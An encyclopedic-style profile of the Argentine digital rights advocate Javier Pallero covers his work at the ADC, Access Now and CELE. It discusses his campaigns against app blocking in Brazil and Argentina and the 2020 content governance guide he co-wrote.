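# Javier Pallero: the career and public work of an Argentine digital rights advocate

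## Training and posts, from Córdoba to Access Now and CELE

Javier José Pallero is an Argentine internet policy analyst and digital rights activist. According to Access Now's *Javier Pallero (Archived Bio)*, he worked for several years with digital rights groups in Argentina before joining Access Now, an international organisation, where he stayed for roughly eight years and rose to policy director. By December 2023 he was coordinating advocacy for CELE, a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires whose full name is Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión y Acceso a la Información.

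Digital rights are human rights, such as free expression and privacy, as they apply to the internet and other digital technology. The groups that defend them spend much of their time on draft laws. They read bills, publish analyses, write to legislators and seek allies to sign joint letters. One example from Pallero's first year at Access Now is Paraguay's "Pyrawebs" bill, which would have made internet providers store metadata on their customers' communications (who contacted whom and when, but not what they wrote) for one year. The lower house rejected it in March 2015, but its sponsors pressed on in the Senate. Access Now published a warning in Spanish and English on 1 June, and three days later the Senate voted the bill down for good. It is hard to tell how much the campaigners influenced that vote. Access Now itself attributed the lower house's vote to broad public discontent.

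Access Now does this kind of work across the world. It was founded in 2009 and has a New York postal address, according to *Access Now*, an entry in Digital Watch's online reference on internet governance. By its own account, it has six programmes: technical support, policy, advocacy, legal interventions, grants to grassroots groups, and convenings such as its conference, RightsCon. The technical staff run a round-the-clock helpline for people whose digital security is at risk. The organisation has had staff in fifteen cities, including Córdoba. Arzu Geybulla and Alejandro Mayoral Baños have been its co-executive directors since January 2026, according to its announcement, *Strengthening The Foundation* (2026). Pallero belonged to the policy programme, which advises governments and companies on their rules and argues with them about rules it considers bad.

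Many of those arguments are about intermediaries, the companies that carry, host or index what others publish. Suppose a woman in Rosario posts an accusation against a local official. Her internet provider carries the message, a social network stores and displays it, and a search engine lets strangers find it. None of these companies wrote it, but each has some power over it. The social network can delete just that post, and the search engine can remove the link while the post stays up. The provider mostly sees encrypted traffic, so it can usually only block the whole website or application, which cuts off everyone else who uses it too.

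Intermediary liability means the rules on when such a company is legally responsible for what its users publish. If the official can sue the social network as though it had made the accusation, the network has good reason to delete anything doubtful, because removing a lawful post does it little harm, while leaving up an unlawful one could be expensive. With no liability, the official, who may be the victim of a lie, can pursue only the author, who may be anonymous. Many countries settle on a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects the intermediary, usually on conditions. The dispute is then over those conditions, especially whether the company must act on a private complaint or only on a judge's order. If it must act on complaints, the company ends up deciding what is lawful. Requiring a judge's order avoids that, but makes people with genuine grievances wait.

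Content moderation is the process by which a platform decides whether to host a piece of content or keep hosting it. Liability rules influence those decisions, but platforms also forbid much legal content, such as spam, and enforce their own rules with software and paid reviewers. A user whose post is removed often cannot tell whether the reason was a law, a government request or the platform's own rules. Pallero's early work at Access Now was mostly about laws and court orders. By May 2019, the publications that Access Now lists under his name included a human rights guide to content moderation.

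### Córdoba and the ADC

Two of his biographies differ on what happened in 2009, the earliest date in his career. According to CELE's author biography, *Javier Pallero*, he began working with civil society organisations that year, on campaigns, legislative analysis and team coordination. According to the event speaker biography *Javier Pallero*, from the Washington policy institute Inter-American Dialogue, Access Now has worked with civil society organisations since 2009.

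CELE's reading, that Pallero has worked with civil society organisations since 2009, is better than the Dialogue's, which makes Access Now the subject. The Dialogue's sentence could be literally true, since Access Now started in 2009, but Access Now is itself a civil society organisation. The two wordings are also so close that they probably go back to one text. If that text was in Spanish, it didn't need to state the subject. CELE's Spanish version has "Desde 2009 trabaja con organizaciones de la sociedad civil", which can mean that "he" or "it" has worked with them since 2009. A translator who met those words straight after a description of Access Now could easily have picked the wrong subject. This is conjecture, but the Dialogue's text also changes the "policy papers" that CELE credits to Pallero into "academic papers".

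If CELE's date is right, he joined Access Now about six years after he began working in civil society, which fits the "several years" in Access Now's biography. None of the biographies names the groups he first worked with, so they provide almost no detail about 2009 to 2012.

According to Access Now, Pallero was a teaching assistant in Internet Law and Economics at the National University of Córdoba, and during the same period worked as a consultant and spoke in the local media. It gives no years. The Dialogue describes him as a visiting professor at "a number of universities", which it does not name. He may have given guest classes elsewhere, since the Spanish *profesor invitado* can mean a guest lecturer as well as a visiting professor. The Córdoba assistantship is the more reliable claim because it is the only teaching post with a named institution and subject.

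Pallero held a Google Policy Fellowship in 2013. Google's *2013 Fellows* lists him as "Javier Jose Pallero, Universidad Nacional de Cordoba", with the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC) as his host. Google chose students interested in internet policy and placed them at outside organisations for ten weeks. The fellowship was open to students "of all levels and disciplines" (Lundblad, 2013, *Apply for a 2013 Google Policy Fellowship*). It paid a stipend of $7,500, and each fellow arranged exact dates between June and August with the host (Fortis Santiago, *Google Policy Fellowship for summer 2013*).

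The programme was new to the region. Google (2016) described the 2016 round as the fourth in a row in Latin America, which makes 2013 the first. Only four of that year's 33 fellows went to Latin American hosts. Pallero and Luis Fernando García Muñoz, of Lund University in Sweden, went to the ADC, and two others went to the Chilean group Derechos Digitales. In its call for applicants, Derechos Digitales offered work on "projects and public campaigns about digital rights in Chile and Latin America", and fellows in Argentina probably did similar work. Google, the sponsor, had a stake in the subject because it runs a search engine and a video platform, and intermediary liability rules determine what it is legally responsible for. There is no evidence that it steered Pallero's work at the ADC.

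The ADC, an Argentine civil rights organisation, was already working extensively on internet issues when Pallero arrived. It devoted the first-half 2013 issue of its journal, *Cuestion de derechos*, to free expression in the digital age. The articles covered privacy, copyright, jurisdiction over online speech, new internet domain names and net neutrality (the principle that providers should treat all traffic alike). One, by Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte and Eleonora Rabinovich, discussed the challenges intermediaries raise for free expression.

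Pallero was also a research assistant in public policy and internet governance, according to *PALLERO Javier*, a September 2016 speaker's biography from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The biography lists the National University of Córdoba and the ADC in brackets after the job, separated by a slash, which could mean two assistantships or one that the institutions shared. Google's list of fellows names the same pair, so the research post may have grown out of the fellowship, or may even be the same ten weeks under another description. The biography lists the fellowship separately, which makes that last possibility slightly less likely.

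It is unclear what he studied. His entry in Google's list of fellows implies that he was enrolled at Córdoba in 2013, because the fellowship was for students, but it gives no faculty or degree. Unlike the entries for several other fellows, his doesn't name a law school. The biographies from Access Now, CELE, the ITU and the Dialogue mention no degree either. None of them describes him as a lawyer, though his teaching subject might suggest that he is one.

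### From regional policy to policy director

Access Now has not published Pallero's starting date, so his years there have to be estimated. The main evidence is an undated Access Now notice announcing his appointment as policy director "after five and a half years as our Latin America Policy Lead". In it, Pallero mentions an "unprecedented landscape" and a public health crisis, which points to the Covid-19 pandemic and so to 2020 or soon after.

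Pallero probably started at Access Now in the first months of 2015 and was probably promoted between late June and early October 2020. On 22 June 2020, Access Now's *Brazil Congress moving forward disinformation bill* still quoted him as Latin America Policy Lead and Global Content Governance Lead, so the promotion came later. Counting back five and a half years from that date puts his earliest start in late December 2014. The first entry Access Now lists under his name is dated 2 April 2015. If he was on the staff by then, he had completed five and a half years by early October 2020. Both estimates depend on the figure of five and a half years, which may have been rounded.

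The ITU biography complicates this, because in September 2016 it described him as a policy analyst at Access Now and mentioned no leadership role. If he became regional lead only after that, five and a half years in the role would have lasted until at least the spring of 2022, which looks too late. In April and June 2021 Access Now was already listing job advertisements under his name for an Africa policy manager and a policy analyst in Tunis, and a regional lead for Latin America would have had little reason to recruit for either. More likely, he began as an analyst or the ITU used a generic description, and the notice counted all his time working on the region as time leading it.

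The entries from his first months show what the regional job involved. The entry of 2 April 2015 is about a brief to the Brazilian government on zero rating, in which mobile operators let customers use certain services without counting it against their data allowance. Access Now opposed zero rating as a threat to the open internet. An entry later that month is about Facebook's Internet.org, a programme that Access Now saw as undermining net neutrality in Latin America. An August entry is about a Peruvian decree that let the police obtain the location of any device without a warrant and made companies keep communications metadata for three years. The list mixes signed articles with press releases and joint statements, so an entry shows that he had some part in a piece, but not necessarily that he wrote it.

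His responsibilities then widened. He followed individual countries closely, through episodes such as the WhatsApp blocks in Brazil, and took on content governance, or how states and platforms make and enforce rules for online content, for the whole organisation. His second title in the June 2020 press release reflects this content governance role, as do the 26 recommendations he wrote with his colleague Eliška Pírková, which Access Now published in March 2020. According to the appointment notice, he shaped both the regional programme and the work on content. As policy director he took charge of an international team.

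Sources differ on Pallero's title as director. The notice and RightsCon's *Javier Pallero* give "Policy Director", and the Dialogue gives "global policy director". The archived staff biography is headed "Director - Policy & International Programs", but its text still has "Policy Director". Most likely, he was promoted under the shorter title and Access Now later added the international programmes to his post, or at least to its name, though it is not clear when.

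### CELE and the end of the record

Pallero left Access Now between 12 October 2022 and 5 December 2023. On the first date, he was a guest on *Internet of Humans* (2021), a podcast presented by the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis with the writer and activist Jillian York. Komaitis introduced him in the episode notes as Access Now's International Policy Director. On the second date, *We need a constitution of the internet* (2023), an interview by DW Akademie, the media development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, identified him as advocacy coordinator at CELE and described Access Now as a former employer. Neither organisation appears to have announced the move. The list in his archived biography does not help date it because the last entry is from October 2021.

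CELE belongs to the law faculty of the Universidad de Palermo in Buenos Aires and has existed since 2009. It says its purpose is to provide research to journalists, public institutions, universities and civil society groups that defend free expression, especially in Latin America. Pallero thus moved from a campaigning organisation with a worldwide staff to an academic centre with a regional focus, though his post there was still in advocacy. He may already have known Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte, whom CELE's *Informe Anual 2024* (2024) lists as deputy director. Álvarez Ugarte co-wrote the article on intermediaries that the ADC published in the year of Pallero's fellowship.

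No known source records when he started at CELE or whether he is still there. His undated author biography on the website of CELE's legislative observatory describes him as an activist, an analyst and a former director at Access Now, but lists no post at CELE. No later job has been found for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The only activity found after the DW Akademie interview is technical work on the podcast, whose full title names him as editor. Komaitis last thanked him for editing an individual episode in May 2024, and the latest episode in the list came out that November.

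## Campaigns on Latin American laws and court orders, 2016 to 2018

### Brazil's WhatsApp blocks

Pallero's best documented campaign from these years concerned WhatsApp in Brazil. Between February 2015 and July 2016, four judges ordered internet providers to block the messaging service nationwide because it had not given investigators the data they wanted. Providers carried out three of the orders, and courts soon reversed all four, according to a submission by WhatsApp (2023) to Brazil's Supreme Court.

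The block of May 2016 began with a drug trafficking investigation in Lagarto, a town in the north-eastern state of Sergipe. The judge, Marcel Maia Montalvão, ordered access to users' messages but did not get it. According to Freedom House's *Brazil*, a review of internet freedom by an American research and advocacy group, he then fined Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, about US$12,500 and later US$250,000. On 1 March police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, on Montalvão's orders. A higher judge ordered his release the next day.

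On 2 May Montalvão ordered the mobile operators, which had no part in the dispute, to block WhatsApp for 72 hours. Any that refused faced a fine of 500,000 reais a day, then about US$143,000 (Access Now, 2016). Operators could only block the whole app, so the order cut off about 100 million users, according to the Global Network Initiative (2016), a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors. The first appeal failed the next morning (*Brazil judge denies request to overturn WhatsApp suspension*, 2016). Later that day another judge of the state court lifted the block, about a day after it had begun.

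Pallero mainly objected that a block punishes people who are not suspected of anything. Access Now lists a Spanish post of 2 May under his name, with a title that translates as "App blocking in Brazil: exceptions that become rules". Its summary calls the order disproportionate because it deprived "law-abiding citizens" of one of Brazil's most popular communication platforms. He probably wrote the post, since he shared a Spanish text about the order on Twitter that day. Access Now's English post of the same date is also on his profile, but a colleague probably wrote it, because it has no byline, quotes his tweet and introduces him as "our Latin American policy analyst".

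This argument about proportionality had already succeeded in court. In December 2015 a São Paulo judge ordered a 48-hour block, but a higher court lifted it after about twelve hours, ruling that such a broad measure was disproportionate to the company's failure to comply. Access Now (2015) explained the decision in a statement that listed Pallero and a colleague, Deji Olukotun, as contacts. It also noted that a temporary injunction sets no precedent in Brazil, so another judge could still order a block.

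Proportionality doesn't settle what a judge should do when a company ignores a lawful order in a serious case. Montalvão had tried fines and an arrest before the block. Daniela Barbosa, the Rio de Janeiro state judge who ordered the third block in July 2016, complained that WhatsApp had withheld data from criminal investigations. She wrote that she had even asked for encryption to be disabled between the people under investigation, according to *Brazil*, a statement from the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. The telecoms company Telefónica publicly criticised WhatsApp after the December block. Access Now replied with an open letter, *After Brazil shutdown, WhatsApp deserves support, not blame*, which argued that providers should jointly resist such orders.

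WhatsApp said that it could not provide information it did not have, and that it did not store messages on its servers. In April 2016 it extended end-to-end encryption, which lets only the users' own devices read a message, to everyone. This defence is a good answer to a demand for the text of messages but a weaker one to a demand for account information, which encrypting messages does not by itself hide from the company. In the São Paulo case, the court had asked for message logs and information about a user in July 2015, before the April change. The Lagarto proceedings were under seal, according to a public note from the Sergipe court reproduced in the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 403 / SE*, so outsiders could not check exactly what the judge had asked for. Access Now conceded in 2015 that Facebook had not been transparent enough about WhatsApp's handling of user data.

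Critics also disputed whether the law allowed such blocks. The judges relied on article 12 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 law on internet rights, which includes the "temporary suspension of activities" among its penalties. Access Now argued that the article punishes companies for breaking the law's data protection rules. If so, the São Paulo judge had used a privacy safeguard to punish a company for not handing over private information. Freedom House reports that specialists also objected that the article does not specifically mention suspending an application or service. But Freedom House itself describes the article as applying to companies that violate Brazilian law, a broader reading than Access Now's. Access Now wanted clear standards for applying the article and did not ask for its repeal.

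Pallero also warned that Congress was about to make blocking easier. A parliamentary commission on cybercrime was finishing a report that proposed seven bills. According to Access Now, one of them would have made it normal for judges to block services over a wide range of offences, including copyright infringement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, pointed out that the WhatsApp order came one day before the commission's expected decision (EFF, 2016). In a press report excerpted in Stanford CIS's *WhatsApp Goes Through Judicial Revolving Door in Brazil*, Pallero said that the proposals would explicitly allow app blocking and so increase the number of cases. This remark is more clearly his than any other material from the campaign, because the report attributes it to him by name.

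The commission adopted its report on 4 May by 17 votes to 6. By then it had dropped some of its first proposals, after what Freedom House describes as a significant backlash from activists and civil society. The final text kept a narrower blocking power, which would let courts block sites and applications hosted abroad if these were mainly devoted to crimes with a minimum sentence of two years, but it exempted messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Pallero was therefore right that the report would authorise blocking, though the adopted version would not have covered the kind of service that Brazilians had just lost. It is unclear what became of the proposal.

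Facebook had its own reasons to fight the blocks. WhatsApp was losing users, and its competitor Telegram gained more than seven million in Brazil within 24 hours of the May block. Reuters (2016) reported that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged Brazilians to rally outside Congress for a law against such blocks. Facebook and the digital rights groups were on the same side of this issue, although Access Now had criticised the company only months before. EFF, ARTICLE 19 and the Global Network Initiative also opposed the blocks, but they issued their own statements and may not have worked with Pallero's campaign.

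Barbosa ordered operators to block WhatsApp until Facebook complied. The Supreme Court's chief justice, Ricardo Lewandowski, suspended the order within hours because it apparently violated freedom of expression, according to Meyer (2016), in *Supreme Court Gives WhatsApp Back to Millions of Brazilians*. His decision, made in a case called ADPF 403, was preliminary. Whether judges may block an app in this way remained undecided in that case and in a second one, ADI 5527.

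ADPF 403 grew out of the Lagarto order. A political party, the PPS, asked the court to forbid judges to suspend WhatsApp. According to the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 403 / SE* (2023), the federal prosecutor general's office objected that the party had not supplied a copy of the order and that the case had lost its purpose once the Sergipe court suspended the order. The court held a joint public hearing on this case and ADI 5527, a direct constitutional challenge, on 2 and 5 June 2017. *Contribuição por escrito* (2017), by the São Paulo research centre InternetLab, gave the justices data on when Brazilian courts had suspended applications and explained why WhatsApp had not complied. It is unclear whether the court has since given a final judgment in either case.

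In September 2024, in a different dispute, a panel of five Supreme Court justices unanimously upheld the decisions that had led to a ban on X, formerly Twitter. One justice, Flávio Dino, said that economic power gives no company immunity from Brazilian jurisdiction, according to Brasil de Fato. The judges in the WhatsApp cases had made a similar complaint. Access Now condemned the suspension of X, but Pallero had left the organisation by then.

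### The Buenos Aires blocking bill

In early August 2016, three months after the Lagarto order, Pallero faced a similar proposal in Argentina. Two Buenos Aires city legislators, Daniel Presti and Claudio Palmeyro, introduced a bill that would have let local criminal justice officials demand the blocking of websites and apps across the city. Unlike the Brazilian orders, which judges had signed, these demands would not have needed a judge's approval. The bill's stated purpose was to prevent "unlawful conduct", a phrase broad enough to cover both minor and serious offences.

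Access Now's *App blocking in Argentina* sets out the case against the bill in most detail. It has no byline, but it appears on Pallero's profile with the date 7 September 2016. It argues that only Argentina's federal government and Congress may regulate telecommunications between provinces, and that a block imposed by a city would affect people outside it. It also criticises the bill's vague wording and calls blocking an entire site or app excessive. Since people commit many offences through everyday apps, a power to block any app used for a crime could apply to almost all such apps.

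The technical objection is that a city can't easily keep a block within its borders. An internet provider can block a site by refusing to look up its domain name or by dropping traffic to its numerical address. But the provider's equipment also serves customers outside the city, and limiting the block to those inside it is difficult and expensive. Unrelated services may also share an address, so blocking it blocks all of them.

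In April 2016 a Buenos Aires judge ordered providers to block the ride-hailing app Uber because it did not comply with the rules for public transport. The providers answered that they could not limit the block to one city, according to Freedom House's report on Argentina. A year later an appeal court responded by ordering a nationwide block, though it is unclear whether anyone carried it out, and Uber kept operating in the capital. The case strongly supports Access Now's technical argument. It also shows that requiring a court order would not have fixed the bill's main defect, because a judge can also order an excessive block.

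There is no known statement by Presti or Palmeyro defending the bill. The obvious argument for it is speed, since a fraudulent site can keep taking people's money while a prosecutor waits for a judge. Access Now instead proposed giving police and courts more resources and training to pursue particular suspects, and improving cooperation between internet companies and local authorities.

On 29 August a group of civil society and academic organisations published a joint statement against the bill. Access Now, which lists the statement under Pallero's name, described the wider opposition as a mix of civil society groups, companies, academics and technologists. The signers' names are not known, so it is uncertain which of them worked with him directly. The ADC, which had hosted his Google fellowship, published its own criticism, also on 29 August. An Access Now petition passed 20,000 signatures,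 and by early September the legislators had suspended the vote.

Access Now credited the suspension to the petition and the press coverage that followed. The timing makes that plausible, but no account from the legislators confirms it. On 2 September a Spanish post, also on Access Now's list of his work, described the bill as a plan that refused to die, because its sponsors could still bring back an amended version. Freedom House later reported that the sponsors had withdrawn the bill before any debate, but the news article it cites is from 1 September, so "withdrawn" may refer to the suspension. There is no sign that the city ever adopted the bill.

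In December 2016, a national bill proposed an ombudsman for social networks who could order the temporary suspension of websites and user profiles, again without a judge. Pallero kept working on the subject, and a May 2017 post on his profile described app blocking as an abusive practice across Latin America.

### Argentina's intermediary liability bill

Pallero supported some internet regulation and opposed some. In June 2016 his profile listed a post urging Brazil to keep the decree implementing the Marco Civil's rules on net neutrality and data security. In May 2017 it listed several posts against applying telecom-style rules to online services. The clearest example of his support for legislation is an Argentine bill on intermediary liability. On 8 November 2018 digital rights organisations asked Argentina's deputies to pass it, and Access Now lists their joint statement under his name.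 It is not known who signed the statement or how much of it he wrote.

The Senate had approved the bill in November 2016. Its main rule was that only a judge could require an intermediary to remove content; a private complaint or a government agency's order would not be enough. The text sent to the Cámara de Diputados (2016), the lower house, defined internet service providers broadly, including both companies that connect users to the internet or carry their traffic and those that offer services and applications on it. In the earlier example of a woman in Rosario who accuses a local official online, the official could still complain to the social network, but could not make the network legally responsible for the post without first persuading a judge that the post was unlawful.

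The Senate's bill would have gone further than existing Argentine case law by requiring a court order in every case before intermediaries had to remove content. In 2014 the Supreme Court had ruled that intermediaries are not liable for content they do not know to be unlawful, and that they normally have to remove it only after a court order. It made an exception for "manifest illegality", where a private notification is enough. The court confirmed these standards in September 2017.

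The bill was most open to criticism over the exception. Few people would want a company to wait for a judge before removing a child abuse image. A rival bill in the lower house would have kept private notices for manifestly illegal content, such as child pornography and material that endangers human life or advocates racial hatred. The rival bill's weakness is that a company must first decide what is manifestly illegal. An image of child abuse is usually easy to recognise, but whether a post advocates hatred often depends on context.

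The Senate bill eased the problem by letting companies keep their own content policies and agree with users on other ways to report and remove material. A platform could therefore have deleted an abusive image at once under its own rules, but it would not have been legally liable for failing to act on a private complaint. This would have protected lawful speech from baseless complaints, but left victims dependent on the platform's goodwill until a court acted.

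Campaigners were not the bill's only supporters. The Global Network Initiative (2018) urged the deputies to pass it unchanged, saying that it offered a clear and fair process and would encourage innovation and investment. Some of the coalition's member companies stood to gain from the bill's protection, though that doesn't make the free-expression argument wrong. In November 2017 the lower house's committees quickly endorsed the Senate's text without amendment, but civil society groups and business chambers then issued statements for and against it.

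The bill never reached a vote of the full lower house. Freedom House still described it as unapproved in 2018, and the appeal of that November did not change the outcome. A new bill in the Cámara de Diputados, *Responsabilidad de los Intermediarios en Internet* (2025), covers companies that transmit, store, link to, index or host other people's content. It would require a specific court order for ambiguous or complex material, according to an analysis by Observatorio Legislativo CELE, the legislative observatory of the centre that Pallero later joined. The bill appears to be a compromise closer to the Supreme Court's rule than to the Senate's, because it limits the requirement to such material. There is no evidence that it has become law.

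### Facial recognition in Mendoza

In July 2018 the government of Mendoza, a province in western Argentina, was in talks with the Chinese company Huawei about buying facial recognition technology. Argentine civil society groups sent the provincial government a letter setting out their concerns, and Access Now issued a press release about it on 12 July. The release is on Pallero's profile, but it is unclear whether he helped write the letter.

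Access Now's summary omits the groups' names, their specific concerns and any reply from the province or Huawei. Facial recognition software compares faces on camera with stored photographs. If police use it to search for suspects in a public place, it has to scan everyone who passes. The objection to the WhatsApp blocks, that a measure aimed at a few suspects affects everyone else, would apply here too, but it is not known whether the letter included it. It is also unclear whether Mendoza later bought the technology.

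Between 2016 and 2018, Pallero's profile also listed work on protecting researchers who test electronic voting machines, bills that could have imprisoned people for parody accounts of politicians, data protection laws in Brazil and Panama, and the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove links to information about them.

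## The 2020 guide to regulating online content

Pallero's Latin American campaigns mostly opposed particular bills and court orders, so they show what he was against more clearly than what he wanted instead. *26 recommendations on content governance*, the March 2020 guide he wrote with Pírková, sets out his proposals most fully. In it, they advise lawmakers, regulators and companies on how to deal with illegal and harmful content without suppressing lawful speech.

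It is not known who wrote which part of the guide, so its positions are best read as joint ones. Pírková's name comes first on the guide, which gives Pallero as the contact for questions. Pallero and Pirkova (2020), in *Guide*, summarised the recommendations on Access Now's website on 5 March, with Pallero's name first. Besides their colleagues, they thanked five outside experts: Ben Wagner, Daphne Keller, Mathias Vermeulen, Kate Klonick and Aleksandra Kuczerawy. Kuczerawy's influence is the easiest to trace, because the endnotes cite her 2019 book on intermediary liability for the definition of manifestly illegal content and name her among the sources for the complaint procedures. TSPA's *Civil society recommendations*, a resource list from a professional association for trust and safety staff, includes the guide, though this doesn't show that any company followed the advice.

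### Three types of governance

Pírková and Pallero divide content governance by who makes and enforces the rules. State regulation means binding law. Self-regulation means a platform's own rules, which it applies through content moderation and content curation. Curation means deciding how prominently content appears and who sees it. A social network curates the Rosario woman's accusation against an official if it leaves the post up but shows it to almost nobody. In co-regulation, governments and platforms act together, through either a legal framework or a voluntary agreement.

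The main risks of state regulation are vague offences, rushed legislation and giving companies decisions that judges should make. In early 2019 Australia took 48 hours to change its criminal code so that platform executives could go to prison if their companies were slow to remove "extremist content". Germany's Network Enforcement Act requires social networks to decide what is illegal under German criminal law, though they have neither a court's independence nor its duty to weigh the public interest. The guide also criticises a Honduran bill for proposing to take down entire websites without evidence that this would help, and cites Pallero's 2018 article about the bill.

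When platforms regulate themselves, users often don't know the rules and can't answer an accusation before their post is removed. Moderators work to tight deadlines with little training. Platforms funded by advertising can also profit from curating content in ways that promote sensational material. The guide also warns that infrastructure companies, such as security and cloud providers, can make a whole website unreachable by refusing to serve it. It compares that decision to a state-ordered shutdown, the kind of measure Pallero had fought in Brazil.

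Co-regulation can hide who is responsible. Under the European Union's 2016 code on hate speech, platforms agreed to review valid complaints within 24 hours. The code was voluntary, but companies knew that legislation might follow if they did too little, so they had a reason to remove too much. Officials often negotiate such agreements without parliament or the public. The guide also describes this problem in the early Christchurch Call, an agreement on terrorist content.

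The guide's only original data come from Access Now's security helpline. In 2019 about 311 cases, roughly 20% of the total, concerned content moderation on YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. Some people wanted to recover material they thought a platform had wrongly removed. Others wanted help removing harassment, impersonation or death threats, and many had already tried the platform's own channels. These cases are good evidence that platforms fail some users both by removing too much and by removing too little, but they can't show how often, because the helpline serves activists, journalists and others at particular risk. The guide also reports an increase in such cases but gives no earlier figure.

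Thirteen of the recommendations are for states, ten for platforms and three for co-regulation. Those for states include the scheme for intermediary liability. Platforms should, among other things, publish clear rules, consider local context, let users appeal, and ban users only as a last resort. Co-regulation should rest on binding law and leave decisions about legality to public bodies.

### When a platform becomes liable

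The scheme starts with a safe harbor. A platform is not liable for what its users post unless it knows that specific content is illegal and fails to act. Pírková and Pallero reject strict liability, which would make a platform liable even for posts it didn't know about and so push it to police everything. They also reject full immunity because it leaves victims without a remedy. In their view, American courts had recently granted platforms such immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

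The guide argues that in most cases only an order from a court or an independent, impartial administrative body should count as knowledge. A platform that receives one must act quickly or lose its protection.

The exception is manifestly illegal content, usually exemplified by child abuse material, which anyone can recognise as illegal without further legal or factual analysis. A private notice is enough for such content, provided that the law clearly defines the type of content, most intermediaries could recognise it, and the notice creates no duty to search for similar content. The Argentine bill that Pallero had supported in 2018 had no such exception.

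The penalty for ignoring an order or a valid notice must be proportionate. In its web summary, Access Now's *Guide* gives blocking a service and imprisoning a company's representatives as examples of disproportionate penalties. Brazilian judges had blocked WhatsApp and ordered the arrest of a Facebook executive a few years earlier.

### One post, three complaints

Suppose the woman in Rosario posts her accusation as a video with a commercial song in the background, and a stranger replies with a child abuse image. The social network receives three complaints. Under the guide, each complainant must give a reason, the content's location and supporting evidence, consider any defence the user might have, and declare that they are acting in good faith. Complainants need not identify themselves.

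In 2012, Canada adopted a procedure for copyright complaints called notice-and-notice. Suppose a woman posts a video with a song in it, and a record company complains to the network hosting the video. The network forwards the complaint to her and has no further role. She can take down the video or reply within a set period. If she keeps it up, the company can go to court.

The official complains that the accusation is defamatory. The network forwards this complaint to her too, then waits a week before removing or blocking the video so that she has time to object. The guide calls this notice-wait-and-takedown, but does not explain what should happen if she stands by her accusation. Elsewhere Pírková and Pallero write that a platform should never be liable for leaving up content that is not manifestly illegal, so the network could probably keep the video online until a court ruled. If it deleted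 the video after her objection, it would be deciding a defamation case itself, which Pírková and Pallero want to prevent.

The law can require the network to restrict access to the child abuse image temporarily once someone reports it, without waiting for an order. An independent body should then review the case promptly.

In all three cases, the guide opposes any duty to keep removed material from reappearing. Such a rule, known as notice-and-stay-down, usually means checking every new upload automatically.

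### What the guide allows software to do

General monitoring means checking everything users post, without a time limit. Pírková and Pallero oppose any law that would require it. European case law allowed duties to look only for specific material, within strict limits, but they oppose these too, because software has to examine every file users upload to find a forbidden one.

Two of the recommendations, one for lawmakers and one for platforms, contain Pallero's most detailed known position on automated decisions. Together with the rules on monitoring, they come to this:

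| Use of software | Position in the guide |
|---|---|
| A law requires or encourages platforms to filter uploads | Forbidden |
| A platform detects manifestly illegal content that does not depend on context | Allowed, with transparent policies, independent assessment and the possibility of human review |
| A platform enforces its own rules | Allowed if transparent and consistent with human rights standards, but software should handle only content that needs little interpretation |
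| A platform relies on software alone for moderation | Forbidden; users should be able to request human review |
| A state-backed filter finds a match, and the law treats this as the platform's knowledge | Forbidden |
| Software ranks or recommends content | Allowed, but platforms should explain the criteria and, where possible, let users change them or opt out |

The right to human review lets users ask for a person to look at their case, but it does not require a person to approve each removal beforehand. The guide also recommends that platforms notify users and let them object before acting. An automatic filter that blocks an upload immediately can hardly meet that condition, and the guide makes no express exception for such filters.

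The guide's position on monitoring contains a more serious conflict. Platforms commonly detect known child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints. The guide accepts such tools for this purpose. But it also says that the law should neither mandate nor allow content recognition that results in general monitoring, and by the guide's own reasoning, a hash filter results in general monitoring. The authors probably meant to rule out laws requiring scanning and leave voluntary scanning alone, since they note that no law then prohibited it, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

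The case for limiting automation rests mainly on the claim that software cannot interpret context. That was a fair description of upload filters in 2020, but it is now too absolute because newer language models can take much more context into account. The demands for audits, explanations and human review don't depend on that claim, because a system that understands context can still make mistakes.

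### Slow courts and unreported images

Waiting for a court order can keep harmful content online after a victim reports it, as happened in a case that later reached Brazil's Supreme Court. Someone created a fake Facebook profile in the name of a person who had no account, and used it to insult several people. According to the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025), the victim reported the profile through Facebook's own tool, but the company deleted it only after a court order. The court that issued the order refused compensation, but an appeal court awarded it, holding that Facebook should have acted on the complaint.

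Under the guide's scheme, Facebook would probably have owed nothing, because moderators can't usually tell that a profile is fake just by looking at it, and so the profile would not be manifestly illegal. Pírková and Pallero recognise that some cases need a quick response and that governments often lack the resources to provide one. They propose better access to justice, decisions by independent administrative bodies, and temporary blocking for a few urgent types of illegal content. They also say platforms should hear appeals from people whose removal requests they have refused.

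These are sensible measures, but the guide doesn't explain how a state that struggles to fund its courts would pay for a faster body. It also leaves each country to decide which content is urgent enough for a temporary block. Until a public body acts, many victims still depend on the platform's goodwill, as some of the helpline's clients did. The scheme works best for disputed speech, such as the accusation against the official, where quick removal could silence a true statement. It works less well for impersonation, where the post alone doesn't show who wrote it but checking someone's identity may settle the matter.

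A system of private notices depends on someone reporting an image, but people who share child abuse images in a closed group have no wish to report them. The guide lets a platform search for such images voluntarily, but a platform that chose not to would face no penalty until somebody complained. To defend its ban on requiring platforms to monitor content, the guide cites David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, who warned that such requirements conflict with privacy and are likely to amount to censorship before publication.

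Kaye's censorship argument is persuasive for defamation or hate speech, where filtering requires interpreting what someone meant. It is much weaker for known child abuse images, because context rarely makes them lawful. The privacy objection also applies to voluntary scanning, which examines just as many people's files. The guide therefore gives no convincing reason why a narrow, legally supervised duty to scan for known images would be worse for users than the voluntary scanning it accepts.

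### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) keeps much of the structure that the guide recommends, with separate articles on the liability of hosting services, orders against illegal content and the ban on general monitoring. These ideas had wide support among campaigners. A month after the guide came out, for example, ARTICLE 19 (2020) asked the EU to keep conditional immunity and the monitoring ban. The overlap is therefore not evidence that Pírková and Pallero influenced the Act.

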